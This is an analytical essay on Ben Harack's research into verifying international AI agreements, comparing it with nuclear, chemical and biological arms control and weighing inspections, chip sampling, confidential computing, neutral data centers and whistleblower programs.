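# Ben Harack on what nuclear and chemical arms control can teach AI verification

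## Harack's work and the treaties it draws on

Ben Harack is a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford group that studies how governments could manage artificial intelligence. He works on how AI might trigger a world war, how to prevent one, and how states could check whether others are keeping to AI agreements. His background includes semiconductor physics and a decade of software engineering in Silicon Valley.

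In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a new international body to oversee how states regulate civilian AI. Harack's main work, *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025, with Trager and colleagues), is a long survey of the AI agreements that states might make and how they could check compliance. It concludes that rules about what data centers compute are largely uncheckable today but could become checkable after a few years of serious effort, while detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would stay very hard to check. Harack is the first of 27 authors, and according to the title page, being an author does not imply agreement with every claim. His own view is easier to see in *AI Verification* (2026), his article for Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security. He writes that a parent can usually tell whether a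 child has brushed their teeth, but a government has a much harder time finding out what a nuclear-armed rival is doing, and he thinks AI mostly resembles the nuclear case.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

### What verification is for

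Harack and colleagues define verification as any process that lets the parties to an agreement assess each other's compliance. They call the state that tries to show its compliance the Prover, and the state or international institution that checks it the Verifier. In some agreements, every state is both Prover and Verifier.

States need verification because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals may both prefer mutual restraint to an arms race, but each would do better by cheating while the other holds back, so neither holds back. Restraint becomes possible if they expect to deal with each other again, because a cheater then risks losing the benefits of future restraint, provided the other side notices the cheating.

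The textbook model makes this exact. Suppose a state earns T in a round when it cheats on a partner who complies, R when both comply and P when both cheat, with T > R > P. Let δ be the probability of another round. If the other side notices cheating after k rounds and never cooperates again, complying pays only when

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, a state does better by complying if cheating would be detected within six rounds, but not if detection would take seven or more. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that even fairly impatient states can sustain a deal if they interact often and can respond quickly to a violation. In nuclear verification, the "breakout time", roughly how long a state would need to build a weapon, likewise affects how often a Verifier has to check.

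The model also assumes that someone punishes the cheater. Harack and colleagues accept that an agreement needs enforcement as well as verification, but they leave most of enforcement outside their scope.

### Checking alone and checking together

Unilateral verification relies on satellites, spies and other methods that need no cooperation from the state being checked. It was enough for the naval agreements of the early twentieth century because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval buildup.

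Unilateral monitoring would not be enough for many AI agreements. A satellite can show roughly how large a data center is, but the same chips can do many different kinds of work, and the building looks the same from above whichever kind is running. Espionage sometimes supplies the missing information, but not reliably, and a government that publishes what its spies found may reveal how they found it. Harack and colleagues therefore expect states that regulate AI to use unilateral methods mainly as a cross-check and to rely primarily on cooperative verification, in which the Prover takes part, for example by admitting inspectors.

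Cooperation can make a state less secure, a problem known as the transparency-security tradeoff. An inspector who visits a military base to look at nuclear weapons also sees the rest of the base, and may learn about weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime.

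The tradeoff gets worse as the information the Verifier might see becomes more sensitive. It shrinks when a check reveals little beyond compliance, and it disappears if rival intelligence agencies already know everything an inspector could learn. Harack puts most of his hope in narrower checks. With "privacy-preserving" computation, a state can run agreed code on its private data and hand over only the result, in a form the other side can trust. He notes that earlier arms control tended to rely on human observers, who cannot be made to forget what they have seen.

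### The agreements

The precedents come from nuclear, chemical and biological arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects states to check that they honor the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Through its safeguards, it checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does a similar job for the Chemical Weapons Convention. It inspects member states regularly and can launch a "challenge inspection" of a state under suspicion within 12 hours of notification, as AI policy researcher Akash Wasil explains in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024).

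The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut the two countries' long-range nuclear arsenals, and its verification protocol is 500 pages long. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no formal verification protocol.

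Harack and colleagues discuss the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent and how states came to accept it. They do not assess in that discussion how the OPCW has performed since, which is one reason to read Wasil too.

### Why states accepted one ban with verification and another without

Harack and colleagues write that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. They cite a guide to the negotiations that Thomas Bernauer wrote for a UN research institute in 1990, three years before the convention opened for signature. A guide from 1990 can document the decades of difficulty, but it can't show that solving verification finally led states to sign. The Cold War ended in the same few years, which may have mattered as much.

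The biological weapons ban has no verification system, for two reasons. First, great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously, and the United States and Britain thought biological weapons had less military value than chemical ones. President Richard Nixon reportedly saw little use for germ weapons as a deterrent, since the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union later broke the ban in secret on a large scale. Second, verification could have exposed trade secrets. Offensive and defensive work in biology look so alike that an effective Verifier would have had to gather information on the civilian biotechnology industry.

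These two explanations have very different implications for AI. States that expect AI to matter greatly in war will worry about cheating, so they are unlikely to sign a serious AI treaty on terms as lax as those of the biological one. Harack and colleagues likewise conclude that states may insist on robust verification in any major agreement, given AI's potential strategic value. The trade-secret problem, however, is almost the same for AI. AI developers and chip makers guard their methods closely, and a Verifier would often need to learn something about those methods.

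Civilian nuclear power is a more encouraging case. IAEA safeguards made nuclear trade easier by giving suppliers some assurance that buyers would not use the technology or material for weapons. Over the following decades, states added export controls on sensitive technologies. Harack sees a parallel in computing, where a state might show that its civilian computing power is used for civilian purposes, or that it is not building a kind of AI that other states consider unacceptable, such as a superintelligence.

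The INF Treaty banned some missiles while permitting others that looked very similar, so the United States needed a way to tell whether the missiles leaving a particular Soviet facility were legal. Technical work on this started years before the two sides signed, partly because the method also had to protect the inspected state's secrets. Harack and colleagues expect AI agreements to need purpose-built equipment too. New verification features inside AI chips would take years to design and spread, but separate devices, placed for instance in a data center's network, might take as little as several months of focused work. The INF Treaty shows that states can accept less than certainty. Secretary of State George Shultz testified in 1988 that there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification", and defended the treaty anyway.

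### Did arms control ever restrain a vital technology?

All of this assumes that the treaties achieved something, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been little. Cold War agreements only somewhat restrained a vast buildup of nuclear weapons. The chemical and biological weapons bans came about when nuclear weapons already existed, and at least some of the main powers regarded chemical and biological weapons as relatively unimportant by comparison. On a pessimistic reading, states have never significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute.

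They also offer a more balanced reading, that game-changing technologies have sometimes led governments to seriously consider forms of international control that would have been unthinkable in other periods. They add that the world of 2025 is so different from those earlier periods that proposals that failed then might succeed now.

The balanced reading is only that governments examined bold schemes, not that they adopted any, so a pessimist can accept it. The naval agreements are a better reply, because they capped battleships when many governments saw them as the foundation of national power. Even this is not decisive, because navies shifted their spending to cruisers, submarines and aircraft. The historical case for restraint on something as valuable as advanced AI is therefore thin, and the argument has to rest on what is different about AI. Harack and colleagues point to specific differences.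 The most powerful AI systems need enormous amounts of computing hardware, which is physical and countable. The supply chain for that hardware depends on a few firms at key stages. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture. Modern cryptography also allows checks that Cold War negotiators could not have used.

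### When did inspectors enter nuclear verification?

In a footnote to the 2025 report, Harack and colleagues state that all agreements about nuclear weapon controls before the INF Treaty were verified unilaterally, citing a 2007 article by the American arms control official Rose Gottemoeller. This claim needs correcting, although it is broadly right about the limits that Washington and Moscow placed on their own arsenals. The two governments watched each other mainly by satellite and other intelligence methods.

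The statement is wrong if it is applied to all nuclear weapon controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, and IAEA inspectors were visiting civilian nuclear sites long before 1987. These inspections count as cooperative verification, including under the 2025 report's definition.

Cooperative nuclear inspection therefore has a longer history than the footnote suggests, which helps the case for inspecting AI. But for most of that history, inspectors visited civilian facilities, mainly in countries that had given up nuclear weapons, while the two superpowers kept them away from their own missiles. An agreement on commercial data centers could draw on this long civilian record, but one that covered military AI would have to rely on the much shorter record that began with the INF Treaty.

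### Who should do the checking?

Verification can be direct or indirect. In direct verification, a state or an international institution examines another state's behavior in detail. In indirect verification, it works through an intermediary, usually a domestic regulator, and judges whether that regulator is doing its job. Harack and colleagues expect Verifiers to prefer direct verification because it yields more reliable information, and Provers to prefer indirect verification because it lets them keep outsiders away from their most valuable secrets.

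In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed a detailed form of indirect verification. States would create an International AI Organization, modeled on the bodies that set standards for civil aviation, for shipping and against money laundering, to certify whole jurisdictions instead of firms or AI projects. National regulators would apply the international standards and deal with local companies. The plan differs from an IAEA for AI in this respect because of the transparency-security tradeoff. Under this arrangement, states with leading AI companies would worry less about their secrets leaking abroad.

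Trade restrictions would pressure states to comply. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialized chips to those jurisdictions. States might have to adopt these rules to be certified. The proposal covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues also wanted military arms control, but expected progress there to be slow and difficult.

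Two years later, Harack and colleagues leave the question more open. They write as though a Verifier will check directly, but say this should not be taken as a stance. They also take no stance on whether an international institution is desirable. They think one is most useful when three or more states have to run complicated procedures together, and that some agreements may not need one.

Wasil gives reasons to be careful about copying the existing bodies. Around 2000, Iran secretly began an illegal nuclear program. By his account, Iranian whistleblowers revealed it, IAEA inspectors then found Iran in violation, and the agency reported it to the UN Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations led to the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted extensive inspections. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, which badly weakened the deal.

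The chemical cases went worse. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges for violating the convention, but Russia, which backed Syria and holds a veto in the Security Council, hindered stricter measures. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons. When Wasil wrote in November 2024, the OPCW had not officially investigated the allegation.

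In both Iran and Syria the inspecting body reached a finding, although in Iran it needed a tip to get started. The response, which depended on a few powerful governments, then failed or held only for a while. Better verification technology would not have changed this. The 2023 proposal would at least partly address the problem, since each state could close its market to a violator without waiting for a Security Council vote. But it would work best against small states. Few governments could easily shut out the United States or China, the two countries for which an AI agreement would matter most.

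The nuclear record is stronger on practical checking. Harack and colleagues cite Mauricio Baker's 2023 study *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* for the extensive inspection and monitoring of buildings, equipment and personnel under nuclear agreements. They argue that a state could use similar methods to show what hardware a data center contains and that nobody has altered it since. They also credit Baker with the point that it helps to build an agreement around declarations, because a Verifier can then test a limited number of concrete claims for correctness and completeness. Declarations are formal statements in which a state lists the sites, objects, people or activities that the agreement covers.

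## What inspectors could and could not do

A declaration is worth little unless somebody checks it, and in past treaties inspectors often did. Harack and colleagues expect AI agreements to need inspectors too, and their main precedent is the INF Treaty. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how, for thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate, in case one carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

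A missile factory holds many secrets besides the one an inspector has come to check, so the two governments negotiated at length over what inspectors could see. They were still settling procedures in December 1989, two years after signing the treaty. Negotiators have learned to limit nuclear inspections by closing parts of the site, shrouding equipment, or having inspectors weigh an object and measure its outside instead of looking at it directly.

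Harack and colleagues think a data center is a much easier place to admit a foreign inspector. An inspector walking the aisles sees the building's layout, the machines and the cables, which is roughly what they came to check. The most valuable secrets are the models, data and code, which nobody can read by looking at the machines. This only works if the data center is separate from other sensitive things, so Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI hardware away from military sites where they can.

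The argument is weaker for military data centers, where even the number and location of the chips may be secret because an enemy could use that information to plan an attack.

### Iraq and the fear of exposure

Saddam Hussein's obstruction of UN inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War is the standard example of how fear of exposure can hinder inspection. Sellström, a former chief inspector, reviews the work in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* (2021). Iraq's first declaration of its weapons programs was three pages long. After years of inspections, sanctions and occasional air strikes, the declaration ran to more than ten thousand pages, and the inspectors still could not guarantee that Iraq had disarmed. A US-led coalition invaded in 2003, partly over suspected biological weapons, and the search that followed found none.

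At first Iraq was hiding most of its programs, so fear of exposure was not its only motive. But the fear had some basis. Sellström writes that the inspectors depended mainly on Western intelligence services, which lost their objectivity because the West wanted to topple Saddam. Iraq had accepted inspections after losing a war, whereas states would presumably join an AI agreement by choice. But a government that suspects inspectors of working for its enemies has a reason to stall them, even if it is not cheating.

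### What inspectors would do in a data center

Harack and colleagues propose that, at the start of an agreement, inspectors check all the hardware in a data center to verify that the building matches its plans, that each machine is the one the Prover declared, and that the connections are as described. Inspectors would reinspect small parts of the hardware when the Prover repairs or replaces equipment, or when the Verifier demands a challenge inspection. They would also visit at random to do any checks of the chips that are only possible on site. Between visits, cameras and other sensors would monitor for tampering without recording what the chips compute.

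Other papers divide the work differently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes jointly monitoring every entrance through which chips could come or go, an idea borrowed from START, and estimates that this would take less than two years to set up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check only randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest data centers for interference with remote monitoring.

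*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would use inspectors where other methods are not enough. If the treaty's technical body cannot be sure that certain chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or another approved method must continuously confirm that they stay off. The draft's commentary notes that American meat producers already cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. Using inspectors this way is sensible because they can tell that a machine is off far more easily than they can tell what it is computing.

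### Who should be able to demand an inspection?

Harack and colleagues worry that states could abuse challenge inspections by demanding access to sites for reasons unrelated to the agreement. They therefore want negotiators to define the right to demand these inspections carefully.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They find that formal challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator, because some state first has to make the accusation. They propose a new AI treaty organization that would monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. Unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection.

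With good enough data, automatic triggers would ease both worries, because an inspection would no longer depend on any government's motives. But Harack and colleagues note that even detailed power readings from inside a data center do not reliably show what kind of work its chips are doing, even when no one is trying to disguise it. A trigger might well catch an undeclared data center that uses a lot of electricity, but it would be much worse at catching forbidden work in a declared one. Each false alarm would also send inspectors into the facilities of a state that had done nothing wrong. A great power that wanted to protect an ally could still hold out for a high threshold when states negotiate the triggers. In an agreement between only the United States and China, neither side would have a patron and each would be quick to accuse the other, so abuse looks like the bigger danger there.

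### Too many chips to check

The main practical problem is the number of chips. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia data center chip. The number of physical chips is different, but it is certainly in the millions. Harack and colleagues cite a study that found Nvidia alone shipped 3.76 million data center chips in 2023. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026.

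In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit assumed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, checking 10 million chips once in a year would take 10,000 inspectors, whereas the IAEA had 280 in 2021.

Random sampling takes far less work. If a state has altered 0.1% of its chips, and inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine, the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all unaltered is about 0.999^n. A sample of about 3,000 therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. The sample size needed depends heavily on the share of chips altered, but hardly at all on whether the state has one million chips or ten million. If the state altered only 100 chips out of 10 million, inspectors would need a sample of about 300,000 for the same chance of detection. If they recognized only half of the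 altered chips they examined, they would need samples about twice as large.

Shavit proposes inspecting a sample of chips to catch a forbidden training run, the long computation that creates a large model. Software built into each chip would save a fingerprint of part of the model at random moments. An inspector would check each sampled chip's serial number, read its fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The owner would then have to produce records of a training run that would have left those fingerprints, and the Verifier would check that the run was allowed. One chip from a forbidden run would be enough to expose it. If the Prover does not want inspectors in its data center, it could send the sampled chips to a neutral site.

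In the simplest case, where the run lasts exactly as long as the period between rounds of inspection, the number of chips to check in each round is

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))

Here p is the probability of catching the run, q is the run's share of all chips, f is the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day, and T is the length of the period in days. The term 1 − e^(−fT) is the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one fingerprint.

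Shavit imagines a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10^25 operations. To finish in 30 days, the run would need only about 1,300 chips, or 0.013% of the total. Catching it within a month of its end, with 90% probability, would take about 19,000 inspections a month, or 232,000 a year, which is work for 232 inspectors. Bigger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. If the 10 million chips were H100s, catching the same run would take about 77,000 inspections a year, while catching one 13 times as large would take about 6,000.

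The imagined stock of chips equals about 30 million H100s, roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate for January 2026, though the actual stock may have reached that size since. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. For a training run of a given size, the number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the world's total computing power. Better algorithms raise that number further, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with a smaller run.

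Harack and colleagues cite these calculations when they say that a reasonable number of inspectors could do all three tasks. But the calculations cover only random sampling, not the full check at the start. That check might take less time per chip, for instance if inspectors could treat a sealed rack as a single object, but it needs its own estimate. The scheme also depends on fingerprinting features that chips do not yet have. For that reason, Harack and colleagues do not discuss it at length, although they call it the main inspiration for much of their work.

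Hiring inspectors for AI may also be hard. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

### When one altered chip is enough

Sampling works when a cheater needs many chips, but fails if a single altered device is enough, such as one that lets an outsider into a group of chips that share unencrypted data. To have a 95% chance of finding one bad chip among 10 million, inspectors would have to examine 9.5 million. Harack and colleagues conclude that inspecting finished chips cannot protect against this kind of attack.

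Inspectors might also examine the right chip and see nothing wrong. Shavit expects that an owner who tampers with a chip will usually damage it in ways that are very hard to hide. But a change that the manufacturer built into the design would leave no damage. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and no known method can image them all without destroying the chip. In principle, an examiner could photograph one layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off and photograph the next. No known method can prove that two chips are identical either, so taking a few dozen apart would not guarantee that the rest are free of hidden changes.

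Rival states could monitor chip production together, but chip makers would resist, to protect their trade secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest instead leaving the AI chip untrusted and enclosing it in simpler hardware that both sides can check.

### The case that AI is too entangled to inspect

An inspector in a data center learns little about what the chips are computing, so the visit is safe for the Prover but the Verifier needs more information. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why that information is hard to get. They compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how deeply each is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also widespread, a close look reveals many other secrets, and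 states will not allow it. AI has both problems. Harack and colleagues cite the article as an example of work that found AI verification politically infeasible.

They reply that such work did not consider privacy-preserving technology, which might let a Verifier look closely without learning anything beyond what it needs to check. If the technology is secure, it addresses the fear of exposure, but not the problem of telling acceptable uses from dangerous ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present, and someone would have to turn that judgment into a test that software can run.

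### From inspectors to code

Harack prefers code to human inspectors partly because both sides can examine every byte of a program before it runs and confirm that it will keep and transmit only what the job requires.

The closest existing technology is confidential computing. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a record of the software it is running, so that someone far away can confirm that it is the agreed code. Each side then sends in its encrypted private data, which might be a model from the Prover and a set of tests from the Verifier. The chip runs the tests on the model in a protected area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, and releases only the result.

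The Verifier also has secrets to protect. If the Prover knew the tests in advance, it could build a model that passed them while breaking the spirit of the rules. Some tests are also dangerous themselves, because checking a model for knowledge of biological weapons may require that same knowledge.

Whoever has the machine in their building can still attack it physically. Nvidia did not design the confidential computing on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Harack thinks that the technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but that relying on it might be foolhardy if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

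For more sensitive work, he proposes a neutral data center. A third country or an international institution would run it, both sides would monitor it, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. The Prover would do its ordinary computing at home, on hardware that sends the Verifier cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that can later show whether the data has been changed, without revealing it. The Prover would then send the encrypted data to the neutral site. Computers there would check the data against the commitments, run the Verifier's tests, release the results and delete the data. Each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the site's memory, in case the other tried to seize it.

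Nobody has shown that a neutral data center would be secure enough. Harack and colleagues write that no civilian AI data center is thought to be safe from a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. A site used only for testing could be cut off from outside networks, which would help. Several of their proposals depend on neutral data centers, so they describe whether anyone can build one as a major crux for AI verification.

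Harack and colleagues also accept that a Verifier may trust an automated test somewhat less than a human, so they consider letting a person, whom they call an assessor, examine some of the data inside the neutral facility. The assessor would send out a single yes or no for each judgment, perhaps with a flag that both sides could see from a distance. Afterwards, the assessor might have to stay out of government and AI company jobs for some years. In an extreme case, the assessor might have to live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most situations.

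No human could read a whole training data set, so an assessor would be most useful for short documents, such as a state's plan for using a model, or when an automated test has raised an alarm. A "no" without an explanation would also be awkward to act on, because the Verifier could not say what was wrong and the Prover could not respond to the accusation.

### What the trials have shown

Harack cites a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic as evidence that privacy-preserving verification already works for AI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher wrote a test using made-up stand-ins for the model and the data. Both organizations reviewed and approved the code, which then ran inside a protected H100 on Microsoft's cloud. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the data, running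 the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

The trial was more modest than Harack makes it sound. It used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology data set, although he writes that the code ran on private data from several organizations. He also writes that the approach could be applied at scale today, but Trask and colleagues list scale as a problem for future work because large groups of chips might leak secrets through the timing of their communications. They also had not yet found a way to hide the model's architecture from the outside researcher.

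In a second trial, two outside organizations, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used OpenMined's software to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished prompts. Google DeepMind (2026), which announced the trial on August 27, 2026, called it the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

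This time both sides had real secrets to protect. But the test ran on Google's own cloud, so the company that owned the model also controlled the machines, which a rival government would be unlikely to accept. In both trials, the testers examined only the model that the AI company supplied. To verify a treaty, a state would need to know that this was the model actually in use and that no others had been withheld.

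## Interviews, whistleblowers and controls on staff

If an AI company has withheld a model from testing, some of its employees probably know. Harack and colleagues consider three ways a Verifier could use the Prover's staff: checking the rules they work under, interviewing them, and giving them a safe way to report violations. Harack does not mention interviews or whistleblowers in his own Lawfare article.

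### Controls on staff

Governments already restrict people who do secret work. The Manhattan Project limited its scientists' travel and contacts, and many employers today screen recruits, forbid second jobs and decide which devices staff may use. Under an AI agreement, a state might promise that researchers at a civilian lab will not also work for the military, and try to show the Verifier that it is keeping that promise.

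The state could hand over extensive files on how it manages these researchers while secretly testing their loyalty or threatening them. It would also have to show that nobody else is doing the forbidden work, which is very hard to prove. Harack and colleagues consider having AI systems watch the key staff continuously. But the Verifier would still need proof that nobody outside the watched group could break the agreement, and foreign spies would badly want access to the monitoring system.

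This is why they would rather monitor hardware. It is comparatively easy to account for all the most advanced chips, but extremely difficult to account for everyone who might know a particular fact. Power and networking equipment is also far simpler than a person, and an agreement can require the software on a processor to be simple enough to check.

### Interviews

Harack and colleagues give the IAEA as their precedent for interviews, writing that it can interview declared nuclear staff as part of its safeguards inspections. The document they cite is weak support because it sets a standard for how regulators oversee nuclear safety, not how the agency looks for diversion to weapons.

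Iraq is a better test. In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave UN and IAEA inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private, and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. Many scientists refused to talk unless an Iraqi official was present. The search after the invasion found no biological weapons, so a refusal may have shown only that the scientist feared the government.

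An interview helps the Verifier only if the person knows about a violation and reveals it, whether deliberately or by accident. An agreement can require staff to tell the truth, but that is no reason to believe they will. An engineer who talks freely may also give away secrets unrelated to compliance. Harack and colleagues conclude that states would never agree to a robust interview system where the stakes are high.

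Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest limiting interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions. The Prover could then find out from its own staff whether the Verifier had pressed them for trade secrets. Limiting the questions reduces the risk of exposing secrets, but it also lets the Prover rehearse the answers. Interviewers would look for inconsistencies, since a large group may struggle to tell the same lie convincingly. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

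### How a whistleblower program would work

A whistleblower program is for people who want to talk. The design Harack and colleagues describe starts with a designated group whose members are certain to know facts relevant to compliance. If they might not know those facts, their silence would not be evidence of compliance. Verified digital records might provide this certainty by showing who saw what information and when.

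Each member of the group regularly travels to a secure neutral site, where they can report out of the Prover's sight. Because everyone goes, a visit does not identify anyone as an informer. Each person would ideally give only a single yes or no, to protect the Prover's other secrets. The site would combine many of these answers before passing the result to both sides, so that neither could tell who had reported a violation. Alternatively, a large group could use a digital system over many days, which would release anonymized results only at the end.

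Harack and colleagues also suggest that a whistleblower and their family could receive permanent sanctuary in a non-aligned country. That would protect people whose identity comes out, but it would make anonymity harder to keep, since a family's sudden move abroad would more or less identify the whistleblower. The Prover would also worry that someone who defects to the Verifier's side could pass on every important secret they know.

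Pooled answers can produce false alarms. For example, if 1,000 people answer and each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, through error or malice, there is a 63% chance of at least one false report. A single "yes" would be a reason to inspect, but not enough to accuse anyone.

### How a state could defeat it

The Prover decides who works on a secret project, so it can keep the project away from everyone in the whistleblower program or choose people who are too loyal to report it. It can also privately threaten staff or their families. Even a false threat may keep people silent if they believe that the state will identify the whistleblower or punish the whole group. To rule this out, a Verifier would need to know a great deal about the lives of the staff, and Harack and colleagues point out that even home addresses could be sensitive.

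A simple calculation shows how much these tactics matter. The numbers are only illustrative. If n people know about a violation and each would independently report it with probability p, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person independently has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 92% with 50 people and 23% with five. If threats cut each person's chance to 1%, the chance of a report is only 39% even with 50 people.

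But people who work for the same government are not fully independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state has frightened everyone into silence, and that otherwise each person would report with 10% probability. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 50 people reports is now only about 50%, and adding more people cannot raise it above that.

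Harack and colleagues assume that whistleblower programs can be useful in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects. A state would be unlikely to go to great lengths to hide a minor violation, but it might if its security depended on the secret.

### Do people in secret organizations talk?

Some people in secret agencies do blow the whistle. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined a random sample of well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. Intelligence was the most common industry, with a fifth of the cases. But 73% of the cases were in the United States, and all of the whistleblowers had succeeded in getting their information out. The sample therefore can't show how often people in secret agencies keep quiet, least of all in authoritarian states.

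Whistleblowers suffered retaliation in 57–67% of the 30 cases, and four received death threats. At least 87% appeared to act partly for moral reasons, while money was a motive in 27%, although rewards were rarely available. Moral motives may not lead people to report violations of a treaty between rivals. An engineer who would report fraud to a regulator might think it treason to report their own country to a foreign power.

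The Soviet biological weapons program is the best evidence that people can expose a military secret. The treaty that banned such weapons had no inspections. Western governments had suspicions, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but learned the program's size from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, which ran much of the program under civilian cover, left for the United States in 1992. Both had held senior posts in the kind of project where Harack and colleagues expect whistleblower programs to fail.

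However, Pasechnik defected 14 years after the treaty took effect. Tens of thousands of people had worked in the program, though many did not know its purpose. Even in Beri and Baker's sample of successful cases, ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. An AI developer could train several generations of models in that time. A formal program with regular visits might bring reports sooner, but no state has tried one on a rival's secret weapons work.

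### The case for relying on people more

Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates both as highly feasible in less than a year, whereas Harack and colleagues expect hardware-based verification to take several years of serious effort. States could therefore start with these measures and add hardware checks later.

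Large AI projects have also involved many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centers, any of whom might notice an undeclared site.

Staff could also reveal attempts to cheat the hardware checks. An inspector may be unable to detect a change that a manufacturer has hidden in a chip's design. But a person with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people inside the company would normally know about such a change, because it needs several layers of approval. Whistleblowers might therefore report changes that inspectors miss, which is a good reason to use both.

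Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list whistleblowers among the methods a state can use without the other side's cooperation. Their precedent is the reward program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016, information from three people about the bank Merrill Lynch led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards. Wasil and colleagues accept that a determined state could stop employees from contacting a Verifier, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy. But the Prover would have to allow those interviews, so the method would then depend on its cooperation. They also note that a state could evade whistleblowers through secrecy or by keeping the organization small, but offer no specific remedy for this.

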